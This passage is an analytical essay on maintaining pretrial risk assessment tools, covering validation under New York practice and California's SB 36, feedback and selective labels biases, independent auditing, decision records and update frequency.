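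Borrowing data from elsewhere is reasonable for the ranking, which changes slowly, at least in New York, but riskier for the percentages. According to Yolo County's validation of a tool from Ohio, accuracy tends to shrink when a tool moves to a place with different people, laws and supervision. If Sutter County starts sending reminders and Calaveras doesn't, data from Calaveras won't show how the reminders affect Sutter's percentages.

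### When the tool shapes its own evidence

A tool also changes the outcomes that researchers will later use to update it. Suppose 100 people have a high score, and 40 of them would miss court without supervision. The court supervises them all because of the score, and only 25 miss court. Researchers refit the tool on these cases, and it now puts the group's risk at 25%. That is below the county's cut-off for supervision, so the court stops supervising such people, and 40 of the next 100 miss court. The next refit will raise the score again.

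The refit went wrong because it did not separate how people behave with supervision from how they behave without it. New York's form gives the chance that someone will attend court "if released on recognizance," but many people with low scores get supervised release. A court should record what supervision each person had and, where it can, estimate the two risks separately. The most reliable way to estimate them would be to assign supervision at random for a while among people close to the cut-off.

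The selective labels problem distorts the evidence too. If judges release only those high-scoring people whose families came to court, and these people are more reliable than the rest, a tool refitted on their outcomes will underestimate the risk of high-scoring people as a group. A judge who trusts the refitted tool will then release people who are riskier than their scores indicate.

Luminosity and the Crime Lab estimated what each jailed person would have done if released, based on released people with similar records. That is better than leaving them out, but the records omit things a judge can see, such as whether a defendant's family was in the courtroom. California's validations do leave jailed people out. The California Policy Lab, which validated San Francisco's tool, accepted the biased sample so that its results would be comparable with those of other counties.

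A reform that leads judges to release more people makes this problem smaller. The Vera Institute of Justice's *A Year of Unprecedented Change* found that in five New York counties, the chance that an arrested person would be detained before trial fell by more than 35% after the 2020 reform. Suppose a court used to jail 40 of every 100 people with a certain score, and 15 of the 60 it released missed court. If it had released all 100, anywhere from 15% to 55% could have missed court, because no one knows how many of the 40 would have. If the court now jails 26, and 19 of the 74 it releases miss court, the range is 19% to 45%.

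Data on the newly released people are also the most informative, because the old data contained the least information about people like them. So a reform makes the old percentages unreliable but, after a year or two, provides better data for replacing them.

### California's three-year rule

California sets a firmer schedule than New York. The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires local agencies that assess people before trial to validate their tools at least once every three years. They must use their own latest data or, if they have none, a similar county's. They must also publish the tools' factors and points, along with the validation studies. The first deadline was in 2021. An earlier draft would have required validation every six months, which would have been pointless in counties where most cases take longer than that to finish.

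A county can comply with the law without fixing anything, because the law sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require a county to correct or stop using a tool that performs badly. The validations also focus on how well the tool ranks people by risk. For Sonoma, the council reported an AUC of 0.725 for missed court dates, which it called excellent, and 0.595 for new violent arrests, which it called fair. It then checked whether misconduct generally rose with the score. The report does give the rate of misconduct at each score, so Sonoma could tell judges what a score of 4 means locally, but the law doesn't require it to.

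SB 36 also requires the Judicial Council to publish, for each tool, how often judges' decisions differ from the recommendation. This is a useful start, but counties attach different recommendations to the same scores, so a single rate for a tool combines departures from different advice. The Judicial Council of California's annual report for 2024 includes each pilot county's framework, so readers can look up the advice.

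Some counties have changed tools, and the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page marks those that switched. Alameda County used a variant of Virginia's tool in the 2021 validation, but the Judicial Council of California (2024) lists the county as using the Public Safety Assessment. Mesa County, Colorado, went further in 2021, when its chief judge withdrew the order behind its guidelines after a complaint about racial bias.

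A county that switches tools cannot directly compare alignment rates from before and after the switch, because the old and new recommendations come from different formulas. It can recover part of the trend by scoring old cases with the new tool, which would also show how many recommendations the switch changed. This is feasible for the Public Safety Assessment because it needs no interview. A county that drops its tool without a replacement will have no recommendations to compare with judges' decisions in future cases.

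### Who does the work, and who checks it

The agency that runs a tool is the obvious choice to update it because it holds the data and prints the form, but it also has a reason to find that its tool works. In New York, the agency that administers the assessment also carried out the revalidation. When the city built the tool, two outside teams separately looked for the best factors, and one confirmed the other's model. A city that can't afford two teams for every update could ask outsiders to repeat the agency's calculations every few years.

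Outsiders can do that only if they can get the data. Under SB 36, the Judicial Council may share individual records only with researchers who sign a contract, and only with safeguards for anonymity. New York's agency gave Goh and colleagues anonymous records but, to make it harder to identify anyone, replaced the exact charges with broad groups, one of which combined robbery, sex offenses, homicide and kidnapping. As a result, the researchers couldn't test whether particular charges explained judges' departures. The city's own project is a better precedent, because a state agency replaced names with codes and then sent full criminal histories to the two teams. Independent evaluators could work with similar files on a secure computer.

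Cost matters most for small counties. California gave its courts money for validation in 2019, and the council did the work centrally for 17 of them. Linking the records is probably the most laborious part, and a state can do it once for many counties. Counties can also save the most on this step by keeping better records from the start. For this reason, the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* recommends standard ways of recording bookings and demographic details. It also recommends regular revalidation.

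An agency can easily publish its factors and scoring, as the New York City Criminal Justice Agency does. Because the designers of that agency's tool published the original table, anyone can see that the points have not changed since 2020. An agency that updates its form should keep every earlier version online, with the dates when judges used it.

Staff can replace a percentage that the data show to be wrong. But changing a cut-off changes who is recommended for release, so that decision should come from a legislature, a court's rule-making body or someone else the public can question.

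### What to record with each decision

Suppose that in February 2026 a New York judge has a form that puts a woman's chance of attending court at 71%, based on her 13 points and misdemeanor charge. The judge rejects the form's recommendation and orders supervised release. In 2027 a reviewer looks up her score in the current guide, sees 62%, and thinks the judge was sensibly cautious, so the reviewer has no reason to ask why the judge departed from the form. The reverse mistake is more serious, because a judge could look careless for releasing someone whom the form rated a good risk at the time.

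To judge the decision fairly, the reviewer needs a record made at the hearing, which the judge and staff can't change afterward.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Points from November 2019, percentages from 2014 cases |
| Facts entered | Warrant three years ago, one pending case, and so on |
| Score and percentage shown | 13 points, 71% |
| Recommendation and version of the cut-offs | Release on recognizance, 2019 cut-offs |
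| Decision | Supervised release |
| Judge's reason | Has no fixed address from next week |

The facts need their own entry because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. New York's tool leaves out sealed cases, so if a court seals one of the woman's convictions in 2027, recalculating her score will not give the one the judge saw.

With this record, a court can ask whether the decision was reasonable given the form the judge had, and whether it was right given the best current estimate. The judge should answer for the first. If the decision was reasonable but the estimate was wrong, the people who maintain the tool should explain why. A court still can't tell from the record whether the judge read the form. New York's agency has sent observers to thousands of hearings to note whether anyone mentions the assessment, and a court could use a sample of such observations to fill this gap.

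### How often to update

Frequent updates keep the percentages accurate, but two people with identical records can then get different recommendations because police arrested one in February and the other in March. The second person's lawyer will find that hard to explain to the client. Judges may also stop trusting a form whose numbers keep changing.

Some of that movement would be noise. Suppose the true risk at a certain score stays at 29%, the cut-off is 30%, and the county recalculates the risk each year from 1,000 new cases. By chance alone, the estimate will reach 30% or more in about one year out of four. The county would then switch people with that score between release and detention even though their true risk had not changed.

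Leaving the model unchanged also has drawbacks. Treating everyone with 14 points alike is fair only if 14 points still indicates roughly the same risk as before. If a county knows that its 40% risk estimate should be 27% but keeps recommending detention for consistency, it is repeating a mistake in order to treat this year's defendants the same as last year's.

A reasonable compromise is to update different parts of the model at different speeds. The agency could check the percentages every year, and again once enough cases have finished after a major reform, but replace them only when the change is larger than chance would explain. It could refit the points when the ranking deteriorates or a reform clearly changes what predicts misconduct. Officials could review the cut-offs on a fixed schedule and announce any change in advance, so that lawyers and judges know which cut-offs apply from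 which date.

If an update changes a recommendation from detention to release, the court should offer a new hearing to everyone a judge detained under the old recommendation who is still waiting for trial. The court has much less reason to reopen decisions when an update changes a recommendation from release to detention, because people who have been out for months and attended every hearing have already given it better evidence than a new score would.
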